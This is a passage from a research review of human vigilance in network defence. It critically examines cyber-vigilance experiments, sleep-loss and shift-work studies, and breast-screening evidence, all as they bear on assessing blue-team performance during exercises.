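Lindsey McIntire and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2013. As Guidetti and colleagues describe it, 20 military and civilian cyber defenders each completed four 40-minute sessions in front of an eye tracker. They had memorised three suspicious combinations of IP address (the number that identifies a machine on a network) and port (the number that identifies a service on that machine), and they pressed a button when one appeared. At the same time, they watched a graph of network traffic and pressed a button when the traffic rose above a red line.

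Detection fell during the sessions, and according to the review, the decline began in under 20 minutes. Blinking, eyelid closure, pupil size and pupil movement changed as detection fell. McIntire's team suggested that supervisors could use such measurements to tell when an operator needs a rest. This is appealing because a camera can record someone's eyes all day, whereas real attacks are too rare to measure detection continuously.

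Even so, an average change over 40 minutes does not show that a particular person is about to miss something. The need for sensors is also a practical obstacle. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), laboratory estimates of mental load from bodily signals now exceed 90% accuracy, but only with body-worn and eye-tracking equipment. High mental load also does not necessarily mean that someone is missing things, since a person can work very hard and still catch everything.

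Guidetti and colleagues doubt that McIntire observed a true vigilance decrement. They argue that participants judged each address in isolation, so the mental load eased as the session went on. But this seems to support a true decrement, because if the task became easier and people still detected less, difficulty can't explain the decline.

Their other objections are stronger. The events came at a fixed pace on a single monitor, and the task left out eight of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense expects of network defence analysts. Defenders work about 10.5 hours a day, according to an Air Force survey that the review cites, so forty minutes of the task might even have been a welcome break. McIntire's team also did not report detection separately for the memorised addresses and the red line. That comparison could have shown whether relying on memory makes the decline steeper,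 as Parasuraman and Davies had proposed for simpler tasks.

Vincent Mancuso and colleagues built the next task in 2015. Participants memorised four details of a fictitious hacker's traffic and had to act on any log entry that matched at least three of them. The display also coloured each entry by its number of matches, in imitation of Air Force software, so participants could ignore the text and wait for purple or red. Guidetti and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a participant was reading the text or watching the colours. The same uncertainty applies to analysts whose consoles colour their alerts, and performance might well decline at a different rate for each method.

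### Forty minutes of matching addresses

The most detailed figures on time come from an experiment at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues summarised it in conference proceedings (*Cyber Vigilance*, 2014) and gave the full results in a longer article, also called *Cyber Vigilance* (2016). Both papers describe a 40-minute task with the same two variables and the same findings, and the 2016 article names McIntire's study as the only earlier one on vigilance in cyberspace. The two papers almost certainly report the same experiment, so they should count only once as evidence.

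The 24 volunteers came from the base and the surrounding area and received $45 each. They watched a list of six network connections, each with a source address and port and a destination address and port. Every few seconds, a new connection appeared at the top and the oldest dropped off the bottom. A signal occurred when the new connection's source address and port, or its destination address and port, exactly matched those of a connection further down. Volunteers had three seconds to press the space bar.

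Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that software could do this matching easily. They meant the task to represent the period after a new kind of attack appears, when people have to look for it because nobody has yet written a rule to detect it.

Each new connection required up to ten comparisons, because two address-and-port pairs each had to be checked against five older ones. Half the volunteers saw 8 new connections a minute and half saw 16. Researchers usually treat 24 a minute as the boundary between slow and fast vigilance tasks, but people in pilot tests could not do this task effectively at that rate. Within each half, six people had signals in 5% of the updates and six had them in 20%. Everyone first practised for 15 minutes while a recorded voice announced hits, misses and false alarms. The feedback stopped when the real vigil began.

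| Pace and signal probability | Signals per person in ten minutes | Minutes 0–10 | Minutes 10–20 | Minutes 20–30 | Minutes 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 5% | 4 | 87.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Fast, 5% | 8 | 60.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Slow, 20% | 16 | 95.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Fast, 20% | 32 | 77.1% | 77.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Mean of the four | | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 69.1% |

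Mean detection stayed near 80% for half an hour and then dropped by about 11 percentage points. If time on task had no effect, differences this large between periods would arise less than 1% of the time. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that detection on a network-like display can decline within 40 minutes, but weak evidence about the size of the decline, when it begins and which conditions cause it.

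The slow condition with rare signals illustrates the problem. Its six volunteers saw only 24 signals between them in each ten-minute period. They caught 23 in the third period and 18 in the fourth, so the drop from 96% to 75% is a difference of five signals. The published standard error for that last period fits only two patterns. Either one person missed all four of their signals and two others missed one each, or two people missed three each. Either way, one or two people account for most of the misses.

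The overall mean also weights the four conditions equally, although one contained eight times as many signals as another. If every signal is weighted equally instead, detection falls from 80.6% in the first period to 73.6% in the last, which is 7 points rather than 11.

Detection did not fall in the fast condition with frequent signals, which supplied more than half of all the signals. In the slow condition with frequent signals, it fell in every period from the start. Overall, performance held steady for half an hour and then dropped suddenly. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that the volunteers, who believed they were doing important Air Force work, kept up their effort for that half-hour and then ran short of mental resources. But the steady half-hour may result from averaging four differently shaped curves. The differences between the curves may not be real either, because a statistical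 test found no reliable difference in how the conditions changed over time. With only six people in each condition, though, the test could have detected only a large difference.

The results also cannot show whether the volunteers lost sensitivity or became more cautious. False alarms occurred on fewer than 1% of occasions, and Sawyer and colleagues did not analyse them further. If the rate was 0.5% in the first ten minutes and greater caution caused the whole fall in detection, the rate would have dropped to about 0.18%. Across all 24 volunteers, that is a change from roughly 13 false alarms to 4, too few to support a firm conclusion. Thomson and colleagues raised this difficulty about vigilance research in general.

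Some of the additional misses may have been late detections. The software counted any response after three seconds as a false alarm, even when the volunteer had correctly spotted a match still on the screen. Volunteers missed 25 more signals in the last ten minutes than in the first. The 1% limit would have allowed about 100 false alarms over the whole experiment, so all 25 could have been slow but correct responses. In a SOC, alerts wait in a queue, so a response after four seconds would normally be as good as one after two.

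### Thirty-minute shifts

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that a 30-minute shift "should be beneficial" for operators. The idea is worth testing, but their experiment did not test it, because no group rested after half an hour and no fresh observer took over. The 30-minute figure is the last point at which average performance was still high. The results do not support a single threshold, since performance in one condition had already fallen 7 points by then, while in another it had not fallen after 40 minutes.

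The 40-minute session was also too short to show how much relieving observers regularly would improve detection over a full day. If detection levels off at around 69%, relief every half-hour would add roughly 11 percentage points for the rest of the day, provided that each newcomer starts at 80%. If detection keeps falling, relief would add much more. The classic experiments that Teichner pooled suggest that detection levels off, but their displays were much simpler.

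Shorter shifts also have drawbacks. If a new person takes over a seat every 30 minutes, there are 48 handovers a day instead of three, and the team could lose track of an investigation at each one. In a team of ten with about two people at the screens at any hour, those two could take turns, but then only one would be watching.

Going by Helton and Russell's results, a centre could get some of the benefit by rotating analysts between a live display and other work within a normal shift. Analysts who work through a queue would gain less because they already switch tasks.

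### Pace and rarity

In Sawyer's experiment, the pace of the display affected detection more than time on task did. Over the whole vigil, volunteers caught 88.8% of signals at 8 connections a minute and 66.5% at 16. This 22-point gap was twice the fall in average detection over time, and it was already large in the first ten minutes. In simpler vigilance tasks, a faster pace usually makes the decline steeper, but it did not clearly do so here.

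Signal probability also affected detection, mostly at the faster pace. At 8 connections a minute, volunteers caught about 89% of signals whether signals were rare or frequent. At 16 a minute, they caught 77% when signals were frequent and 56% when they were rare. This combined effect fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, defenders with enough time for each event can detect rare signals about as well as frequent ones, at least when as few as one event in twenty is a signal.

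These findings make it harder to compare different hours of an exercise. If the first afternoon is busy and the second night is quiet, defenders inspect events at different rates in the two periods, and different proportions of those events are real attacks. Either difference could hide a decline caused by fatigue or look like one.

Signals in a working SOC are far rarer than in any of these conditions. If they were as rare as Yang and colleagues found them to be in real alerts (0.01%), a volunteer seeing 16 connections a minute would wait more than ten hours, on average, for one signal. Most 40-minute sessions would contain none, leaving the experimenter with no detections to measure. Sawyer and colleagues chose 5% as their low rate for this reason, although they thought the true rate was probably well below it.

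Research on deceptive email faces the same problem. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate messages, and notes that a realistic proportion would require each participant to judge far more emails. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) came closer to realistic conditions in *Hacking The Human*, which simulated a clerical job handling messages that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant dealt with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the participants were 30 undergraduates with brief training. They could download an attachment, upload one and reply, or report the message as suspicious. They knew the study was about phishing, but not how many messages were attacks.

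Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Psychologists call this a prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. Sawyer and Hancock found that accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so equal proportional cuts in the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

A rate of 1% means only three attacks among 300 emails, so each person's detection rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A logarithmic curve through three attack rates is also a poor guide to accuracy at 0.01%. If accuracy kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold cut in the rate, it would eventually drop below zero, so the curve must flatten somewhere. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its shape, especially since the results of Sawyer's network task were in the same direction at the faster pace.

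If Craig's account of vigilance is right, the effect of rarity can be mistaken for the effect of time. The email experiment compared attack rates rather than time on task, so it doesn't show how quickly people adjust to a low rate. According to *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a vigilance decrement may have an important influence on who falls for such messages, but researchers have yet to establish this.

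Sawyer and colleagues suggest that supervisors could add artificial signals when real ones are rare. This would keep defenders in the habit of finding something and let supervisors measure detection continuously. Citing Craig, they note the drawback that artificial signals also lead people to raise more false alarms, which their colleagues then have to spend time on. In a trial of an AI attacker, the test signals would also alter the defenders being measured, because a team that finds a planted attack every hour is more alert than it would be on an ordinary night.

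### Triage and escalation

Sawyer's volunteers could not slow the display down, but many analysts can decide how long to spend on an alert, particularly those who investigate the cases that triage analysts pass on. Greenlee, Funke and colleagues (2016) compared triage with this investigative work in *Stress And Workload Profiles Of Network Analysis*. They took their triage data from Sawyer's experiment, although they report 27 participants and Sawyer's paper reports 24. Their triage findings therefore do not independently confirm that the vigil was hard.

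The escalation data came from a separate experiment. Participants worked through 45 alerts that a fictitious triage analyst had marked as suspicious. For each one, they looked up details in several tabs, including captured network traffic and a database of known threats, and then marked the alert as a threat or not. An alert counted as a threat only if it matched every element of a known signature. Participants worked in any order and at their own pace, taking about an hour on average. Five of the alerts were easy threats that anyone paying attention should have recognised. Two of the 46 participants failed to identify at least four of them, and Greenlee and colleagues excluded their data.

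After each task, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire from NASA, with scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Triage | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 76 | 80 |
| Effort | 74 | 68 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 30 |
| Frustration | 43 | 30 |
| Overall workload | 52 | 40 |

Both groups found the work mentally demanding, but only the triage group felt rushed. On a separate stress questionnaire, both groups reported more distress after the task than before. The triage group also became less engaged, as people usually do in vigilance experiments. The escalation group's engagement did not reliably change, and its members worried less after the task than before it.

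If engagement helps to sustain detection, self-paced investigators might decline more slowly than people watching a live display. Greenlee and colleagues can't establish this because they analysed workload and stress, not changes in detection over time. The two groups also took part in different experiments at different times, and the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory. All the participants were novices, and an experienced analyst on an escalation desk, with 40 alerts waiting and a supervisor asking about them, might feel as much time pressure as anyone at a live display.

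Pacing still affects what an experimenter should measure. On a paced display, a tired person misses signals because the next event arrives before they have dealt with the last one, whereas in a self-paced task the same person can take longer and stay as accurate. A study that records only whether analysts classify alerts correctly would then find no decline, even as the queue grows and some alerts wait until the attacker has finished. In a trial of an AI attacker, a delay can therefore do as much harm as a wrong answer.

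### An hour on three screens

In the experiment closest to an analyst's working conditions, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023, *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*) recruited 25 people from a cyber security research cooperative and a pool of trainee analysts in the state government. On average they were 36 years old and had worked in cyber security for about six years. Each completed two 60-minute sessions of the Western Australian Cyber Defense Task, which has a different subtask on each of three monitors.

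The left screen showed 16 icons representing honeyfiles, decoy documents that trigger an alert if anyone accesses them. When an icon began to flicker between green and red, the participant pressed a key combination to escalate it. The centre screen held a queue of alerts, and participants rated the severity of each on a scale they had memorised. Their ratings fed bar charts on the right screen that counted alerts of each type by source address. When a bar crossed a threshold, the participant had to report the address.

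In one version of the task, the researchers held three settings at their most difficult level for the whole hour. In the other, they raised the settings steadily from the easiest level to the most difficult. The flicker sped up from 20 to 48 times a second, which made it harder to see. Signals on the left screen rose from 8 to 16 a minute. The number of bars just below their threshold, which participants had to keep in mind, rose from one to four. Everyone did both versions, with the order balanced across participants.

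Performance improved over the hour by an estimated 0.44 percentage points per step when difficulty stayed at its maximum, and declined by an estimated 0.95 points per step when difficulty increased. If each step is one of the two-minute blocks in which the researchers scored performance, the average rose by about 13 points in the first version and fell by about 27 in the second.

Most individuals followed the average trend. All but one improved in the constant version. In the version with rising difficulty, 24 of 25 declined according to one passage of the paper, but another passage gives 84.62%, or 22 of 26 curves if the group average is counted as a curve. The lower figure seems to reflect cases where the statistical trend and the researchers' reading of the graph disagreed.

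The decline in the second version cannot be attributed to time on task, because the task also got harder every minute. On the left screen, the researchers set the maximum at 48 flickers a second because earlier work by other scientists had found that people's detection of faster flicker fell to chance. Even a rested observer would miss more icons as the flicker approached that limit.

The constant version offers a partial check, because both versions had the same settings at the end of the hour. If participants did worse in the last few minutes of the rising version than in the first few minutes of the constant one, difficulty alone could not explain the difference. The researchers compared the slopes instead. A version that started hard and became easier, or one that changed difficulty in a random order, would better separate the effects of difficulty and time on task.

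The improvement in the constant version looks like a practice effect. After an explanation and a demonstration, participants began a task with three screens, a severity scale and several thresholds to learn. Balancing the order of the versions kept experience in the first session from favouring either version, but it did not prevent learning within an hour. Performance on the right screen improved in both versions, even as the settings became harder. The researchers say the reason is unclear but suggest that participants may have known this kind of work from their jobs.

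The slope shows only the net result of learning and any fatigue. To separate them, an experimenter would have to train people until they stop improving and then measure how their performance changes over time. Sawyer went some way toward this by giving his volunteers 15 minutes of practice, which may partly explain why they did not improve over their session. An experienced blue team on an unfamiliar exercise network is probably closer to the Western Australian participants. Its members know how to do the work but still have to learn the network, so their first hours could easily be their worst.

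The scoring may also have hidden some decline. The researchers calculated performance as

score = 100 × hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

In this task, a miss means doing something else while a signal is waiting, such as rating an alert on the centre screen while an icon flickers on the left. Doing nothing does not count as a miss, so someone who stared blankly at the monitors for 20 seconds would not lower their score. McCarley's group and others have found stronger evidence for such lapses than for any other part of the vigilance decrement. The formula also puts false alarms in the denominator, so a lower score could mean that people detected fewer signals or that they raised more false alarms.

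Guidetti and colleagues nevertheless regard the task as a valid test of vigilance, because performance fell in the version with rising difficulty. Before the experiment, they reasoned that performance on a valid vigilance task should decline over time, and that an improvement would count against the task's validity. The version with constant difficulty failed that test. The results show that performance depends on how demanding the console is, but they do not show that an hour of monitoring tires experienced people.

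### Brain recordings from the same task

Guidetti's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and mitigating cyber vigilance decrement in network defence personnel* (2022), used the Western Australian task to look for signs of the decline in the brain. It tracked oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp. The thesis reports several features of blood flow that indicate when an analyst is experiencing a vigilance decrement, and proposes a new theory to explain them. According to Edith Cowan University, where Guidetti did the research, each version of the task had its own type of brain response, which corresponded to whether defenders got better or worse at detecting threats.

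Because the two versions differed in both difficulty and the direction of change, the same brain response could also mean that the task is getting harder. A supervisor who relied on it might relieve someone who is coping well with a busy hour. A better test would record trained people's brain responses while they work at constant difficulty, long enough for some people's performance to decline but not others', and check whether the responses differ between the two groups.

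### Longer sessions and newer designs

Ndichu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, write the decline over a shift as

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is an analyst's accuracy after t hours of the shift. The experiments in this section supply a few rough values for the first hour. If the share of signals detected stands in for accuracy, Sawyer's averages give a ΔQ of about 11 points for the last ten minutes of a 40-minute vigil. It is close to zero for his volunteers with a fast display and frequent signals. For the Western Australian participants at constant difficulty it is negative, because they improved. So even within an hour the sign of ΔQ depends on the task and on how well people know it, and extending any of these curves to the tenth hour would be guesswork.

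Longer sessions are difficult to run mostly because researchers have limited access to participants. Guidetti and colleagues could not run sessions of more than an hour because their participants had jobs to do. The researchers estimate that varying flicker, pace and memory load separately would have increased each person's commitment from about two hours to eight. One continuous eight-hour session at constant difficulty would have answered a different question, arguably a more urgent one for people who work 10-hour days.

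Some newer designs have more participants but address other questions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an alert-triage experiment with 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners. It would test whether analysts make better decisions when the console presents its trust signals to fit the decision at hand. The paper leaves the experiment to future work, citing limited resources and ethics review constraints. If the researchers also recorded when each participant judged each alert, they could check for changes over the session with almost no extra effort.

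## Experiments on sleep loss, time of day and consecutive days

Vigilance experiments are too short to show how hours awake, time of day and lost sleep affect detection, and all three can change a great deal over a three-day exercise.

Sleep researchers have studied these effects by keeping volunteers in a laboratory for days or weeks and testing them every two hours or so. The experiments last as long as an exercise, but the task is usually to press a button when a signal appears. It doesn't require the judgment that defenders use to decide whether a login at midnight has an innocent explanation.

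### Hours awake and the body clock

The standard account of alertness combines two processes, which Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) describe in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*. Pressure to sleep builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep, while a body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and most weakly in the early morning. Subtracting the clock's effect from the sleep pressure gives a rough guide to how impaired someone will be.

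Sleep pressure and the body clock's alerting signal rise together during an ordinary day and roughly cancel out. Someone who got up at 07:00 has built up a good deal of sleep pressure by 18:00, but the alerting signal is also strong then. Later in the evening the signal fades while sleep pressure keeps building, so alertness drops, and at 04:00 both processes lower it. On this account, if a well-slept defender does worse at 18:00 than at 10:00, hours awake are probably not the reason, and time on task or a change in the alerts is more likely.

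Researchers usually measure these changes with the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). According to *Validity and sensitivity of a brief PVT* (2011), the standard version lasts 10 minutes and presents a simple signal at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, for a total of a little under 100 signals. A response that takes 500 milliseconds or longer usually counts as a lapse. People barely improve at the test with practice, so learning does not hide a decline.

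Lapses matter to a defender mostly as a symptom of sleepiness. Banks and Dinges (2007) explain in *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* that researchers think lapses reflect microsleeps, and that as sleep loss continues, lapses can last well over ten seconds or end with the person falling asleep.

Van Dongen and Dinges describe an experiment in which 13 healthy young men stayed awake for 88 hours. Lapses were rare on the first day and increased with each day without sleep, but the men always did better by day than by night, even after three sleepless nights. A blue team that works through the night and seems sharper at noon may therefore not have recovered at all. Its members may seem sharper only because their body clocks make them more alert during the day.

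Another 13 men followed the same schedule but took a two-hour nap every 12 hours. Their lapses increased far less, but they performed badly just after waking, especially at night. A senior analyst who sleeps beside the operations room and is woken for an escalation at 04:00 is therefore unlikely to show good judgement in the first few minutes.

### Several short nights in a row

Most people in a multi-day exercise go to bed each night, but later than usual. In 2003, Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this pattern. Healthy adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. For 14 nights, 13 of them could spend four hours in bed, another 13 could spend six, and a smaller control group could spend eight. The participants took the PVT every two hours while awake.

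Banks and Dinges report that by the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses a day over nine tests, or roughly 6% of the signals, and the four-hour group averaged 70, or roughly 8%. Lapses kept rising in a nearly straight line until the fourteenth day in both groups, but did not rise reliably in the control group.

Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a web article on the original results, reports that the six-hour group in this experiment reached the level of one sleepless night after two weeks, and only the four-hour group reached the level of two. The article corrects the common claim that the experiment showed two weeks of six-hour nights to be as bad as two nights without sleep.

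The volunteers' sleepiness ratings increased at first, then rose only a little while their lapses continued to accumulate. At the end, when they were performing worst, both restricted groups described themselves as only slightly sleepy. A defender's assurance that they are fine is therefore weak evidence after a week of short nights, and the same caution applies to the fatigue ratings that researchers collect from cyber operators.

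Ratings may be more useful over the first few days. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024), which pooled 44 studies, found that people reliably felt sleepier after one night with two to six hours available for sleep. In the field study *Sleepiness and Fatigue as Consequences of Cumulative Sleep Restriction*, average sleepiness rose from 6.5 to 8.6 points over three days, but that average combined days of short and normal sleep. Fatigue also rose, but not reliably faster when sleep was short.

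Researchers disagree about how impairment accumulates. Van Dongen's group proposed that a person can stay awake for about 15.84 hours a day at no cost, and that every waking hour beyond this adds to a running total. If S is the number of hours slept each day, the total is

E = sum over days of (24 − S − 15.84)

A night with eight hours of sleep adds almost no excess wakefulness, a six-hour night adds 2.2 hours and a four-hour night adds 4.2 hours. Two four-hour nights during a three-day exercise would add a little over eight hours. Lapses rose with total excess wakefulness, both in the groups whose sleep was restricted and in people who did not sleep at all.

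The sleep researcher Charles Czeisler objected that the formula treats even four hours of sleep as a full reset. In their reply, Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) reported a further test in which nine people had two hours in bed each night for three days and did worse than the formula predicted. The formula matched the results once the researchers scaled down the 15.84-hour allowance in proportion to the participants' deep sleep, but they made that adjustment after seeing the mismatch. The formula is a reasonable guide for nights of four hours or more, but too optimistic for a team that relies on naps.

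Mild sleep restriction may impair performance less than some estimates suggest. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group, but response speed in the five- and seven-hour groups fell and then levelled off. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared groups that had 5 and 6.5 hours a night. Performance declined at the same rate in both groups in the first week, and faster in the five-hour group only in the second. The difference between 5 and 6.5 hours may therefore be hard to detect in an exercise of three to five days.

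The 2003 experiment also shows how practice can hide a decline. Its volunteers took a rapid addition and subtraction test as well as the PVT. On the arithmetic test, the control group improved steadily over the two weeks, the six-hour group improved less, and the four-hour group hardly improved. Van Dongen and Dinges point out that without a control group, the four-hour group's level scores would have suggested that short sleep did no harm. Both restricted groups still lagged behind the control group after two nights of recovery sleep, so short sleep may have interfered with learning itself. Short nights could likewise slow a blue team's learning of an unfamiliar network.

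### What a sleepless night impairs

Monitoring a dashboard and investigating an alert use different abilities, which sleep loss affects unequally. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on healthy adults who had gone up to 48 hours without sleep. The table gives the average change in scores, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores normally vary.

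| Ability | Measure | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Lapses | −0.76 |
| Simple attention | Reaction time | −0.73 |
| Working memory | Accuracy | −0.56 |
| Complex attention | Accuracy | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory | Recall | −0.38 |
| Processing speed | Accuracy | −0.25 (not reliable) |
| Reasoning | Accuracy | −0.13 (not reliable) |

An average person who loses 0.76 standard deviations performs about as well as a rested person at the 22nd percentile. A loss of 0.13 lowers the same person only to about the 45th percentile.

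The ranking suggests that a sleepless defender would be more likely to overlook an event on a live display than to misjudge an alert they are actively investigating. This fits the theory that sleep loss impairs monotonous tasks most, because people have to make more effort to pay attention to them than to engaging tasks. A rival theory holds that sleep loss particularly impairs the brain's prefrontal cortex, which would cause more trouble with planning and flexible judgement. Lim and Dinges cite an experiment that supports the rival theory, in which 36 hours without sleep impaired verbal fluency, memory for the order of events and the ability to hold back a response, but not recognition memory. Investigators need to keep events in order to piece together an attacker's movements, so this finding is a reason not to rely on the table alone.

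*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* favours the first theory. Sleep loss impaired volunteers' sustained attention more than their working memory, whether they slept too little for several nights or missed a whole night. Making the memory task harder did not increase the effect of sleep loss.

The finding of a small loss in reasoning is tentative because it rests on only 12 results. One of the tests used takes three minutes, and a tired person may be able to overcome fatigue for that long. Lim and Dinges suspect that sleep loss impairs performance more on longer tasks, but they could not check because many articles did not report test length.

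They also left out studies of decision-making because the outcomes were too varied to combine, so their averages don't cover choices such as whether to disconnect a server that customers are using. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* covers one component of such decisions, the ability to withhold or cancel a response, and found that sleep deprivation impaired it moderately. This might make a defender quicker to close an alert that looks like last night's false one, although the tasks studied did not involve weighing evidence about an intruder.

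### Accident risk over shifts and successive nights

Accident records cover full shifts worked by employees, which laboratory experiments usually cannot. In *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), Folkard and Tucker concluded that safety declines over successive night shifts, with hours on duty and with time since the last break.

Across 14 later studies, the risk of injury was 36% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Risk was also 36% higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first. It was 9% higher on the fourth morning shift in a row than on the first, but chance could explain that increase. After 90 to 119 minutes without a break, risk was 62% higher than in the first half-hour, but that figure comes from three studies and the true increase could be close to zero.

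Estimates of accident risk on long shifts differ. *Shift and night work and long working hours*, a systematic review, reports that the risk at around 12 hours of work is twice the risk at eight. In the later pooled studies, shifts of more than 12 hours had a 34% higher risk. Some of the gap may exist because an average over a whole shift includes its safer early hours.

Not all studies find a night effect. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* compared the days on which hospital employees were injured with other days in the same people's schedules. Injuries were no more likely during night shifts, perhaps because hospitals do less hazardous work at night. The odds of injury were 23% higher during shifts of 12 hours or longer and 33% higher during a shift on the day after a night shift. The last result is still relevant to exercise organisers because it concerns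 people who return to work soon after a night shift.

Injuries become more frequent over a block of nights, but Vieten and colleagues found that rated sleepiness falls. In the sleep-restriction experiment, there was also a gap between how people felt and how they performed. However, the injury and sleepiness studies cover different workers, and *How to schedule night shift work* notes a lack of research on whether the short-term effects of night work cause the later harm to safety.

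A momentary lapse of attention can cause a workplace accident or a missed intrusion, and both are rare enough that a worker can be impaired for hours without consequence. But an injury is immediate, while a colleague may find a missed alert two hours later, in time to stop the attacker. Injuries are also noticed, whereas a security operations centre may never learn of an intrusion it missed. Accident risk also depends on how much dangerous work people do at each hour, just as missed intrusions depend on when attackers strike. A 36% higher injury risk therefore does not imply 36% more missed attacks. The accident figures are better evidence of which hours may be riskier for defenders than of how much the risk rises.

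Permanent night workers may be an exception. The systematic review suggests that working only nights gives some protection because the body clock adjusts. A centre with a regular night team could therefore have more alert defenders at 04:00 than an exercise that keeps its day team awake.

### Long watches after a lost night

Missing a night's sleep seems to make a defender's performance decline faster during a watch, rather than just making it worse from the start. Tucker et al. (2009), in *The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect*, found that responses slowed more over the course of a task when people had not slept. Sleep loss affected their ability to sustain attention over minutes, but not how well they prepared for a signal from one second to the next.

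Van Dongen and Dinges likewise report that sleep-deprived people have far more than twice as many lapses on a 20-minute PVT as on the 10-minute version. A defender could therefore pass a short alertness check at 04:00 and still be missing things 15 minutes into the next watch. The vigilance experiments on rested people probably also understate how steeply detection declines within a watch at that hour, so more frequent breaks should help.

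People also differ greatly in how much a lost night affects them. In one experiment, 19 adults each stayed awake for 36 hours twice, two to four weeks apart. Some had many lapses and others almost none, and each person's pattern was much the same both times. These stable differences accounted for 67.5% of the variation in the results. Performance during the first 12 hours awake was a poor predictor, explaining less than a quarter of the later differences between people. Age may not be a good predictor either. In *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, a 2025 study, younger and older adults differed considerably in signs of falling asleep but little in ordinary lapses.

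About two people are at the screens at any hour, so a team's performance at 04:00 could depend heavily on which two are on duty. If a pair vulnerable to sleep loss covers one attack run and a resistant pair covers the next, comparing the results may reveal little about the attacker.

### Two schedules compared

In the first of two invented exercises, a blue team works from 09:00 to 17:00 on three consecutive days and sleeps at home for eight hours each night. In the second, the same people start at 09:00 and work for 36 hours, until 21:00 the next day, with breaks but no sleep. They get up at 07:00 in both exercises. The table covers the continuous exercise, with excess wakefulness calculated using the 15.84-hour allowance.

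| Time | Hours awake | Excess wakefulness (hours) | Body clock's push to stay awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00 | 3 | 0 | Rising |
| Day 1, 17:00 | 10 | 0 | Strong |
| Day 2, 04:00 | 21 | 5.2 | Near its weakest |
| Day 2, 10:00 | 27 | 11.2 | Rising |
| Day 2, 17:00 | 34 | 18.2 | Strong |
| Day 2, 21:00 | 38 | 22.2 | Fading |

The three day shifts stay within the conditions in the first two rows. Sleep loss and the body clock should have little effect there, so a decline between breaks would mainly reflect time on task. Changes from one day to the next would mainly reflect practice and the team's learned expectations about how often attacks occur. This holds only if people sleep between shifts. If they read log files at home until 03:00, they add about four hours of excess wakefulness a night, and results on the third day also reflect short sleep.

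The continuous exercise mainly shows the effects of hours awake and the body clock, and time on task probably makes both worse. Excess wakefulness is greatest at the end, but detection may be poorest earlier because it also depends on time of day, which the formula ignores. In the 88-hour experiment, lapses peaked at night and eased each day. Testing the team only at the start and finish could therefore miss the worst hours.

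Comparing performance at 10:00 on the first and second days keeps the time of day constant while hours awake rise from 3 to 27, though practice could mask part of the effect of sleep loss. Measuring the effect of time of day alone requires a second group that sleeps until late evening and starts work at 01:00. At 04:00, this group would have been awake for only a few hours, while the original team would have been awake for 21.

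## Work records from other monitoring jobs

In most vigilance experiments, volunteers lose nothing by missing a signal. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four that measured it in real work. Two of the four were about radar, one was about airport baggage and one was about breast screening. In the wartime radar report, detection of submarines dropped after half an hour. In the other radar study, 16 operators watched live air traffic with simulated signals mixed in, and their performance did not decline.

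Breast screening now provides the best evidence. As in alert triage, an expert looks through many harmless cases for a few harmful ones, and each case stays available until the expert decides. Unlike SOC staff, screening staff also find out about many of their misses, because the cancers cause symptoms later.

### Reading mammograms in reverse order

In England, two specialists each examine every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and judge whether to recall her for more tests. They work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order. If specialists detect fewer cancers towards the end of a batch, both will tend to miss cancers in the same women. The trial plan, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, therefore proposed that the two specialists examine each batch in different orders.

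Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this for a year at 46 centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women, recalled 4.14% and disagreed about 3.43%. With the same order, the figures were 0.87%, 4.17% and 3.48%. None of these differences was reliable.

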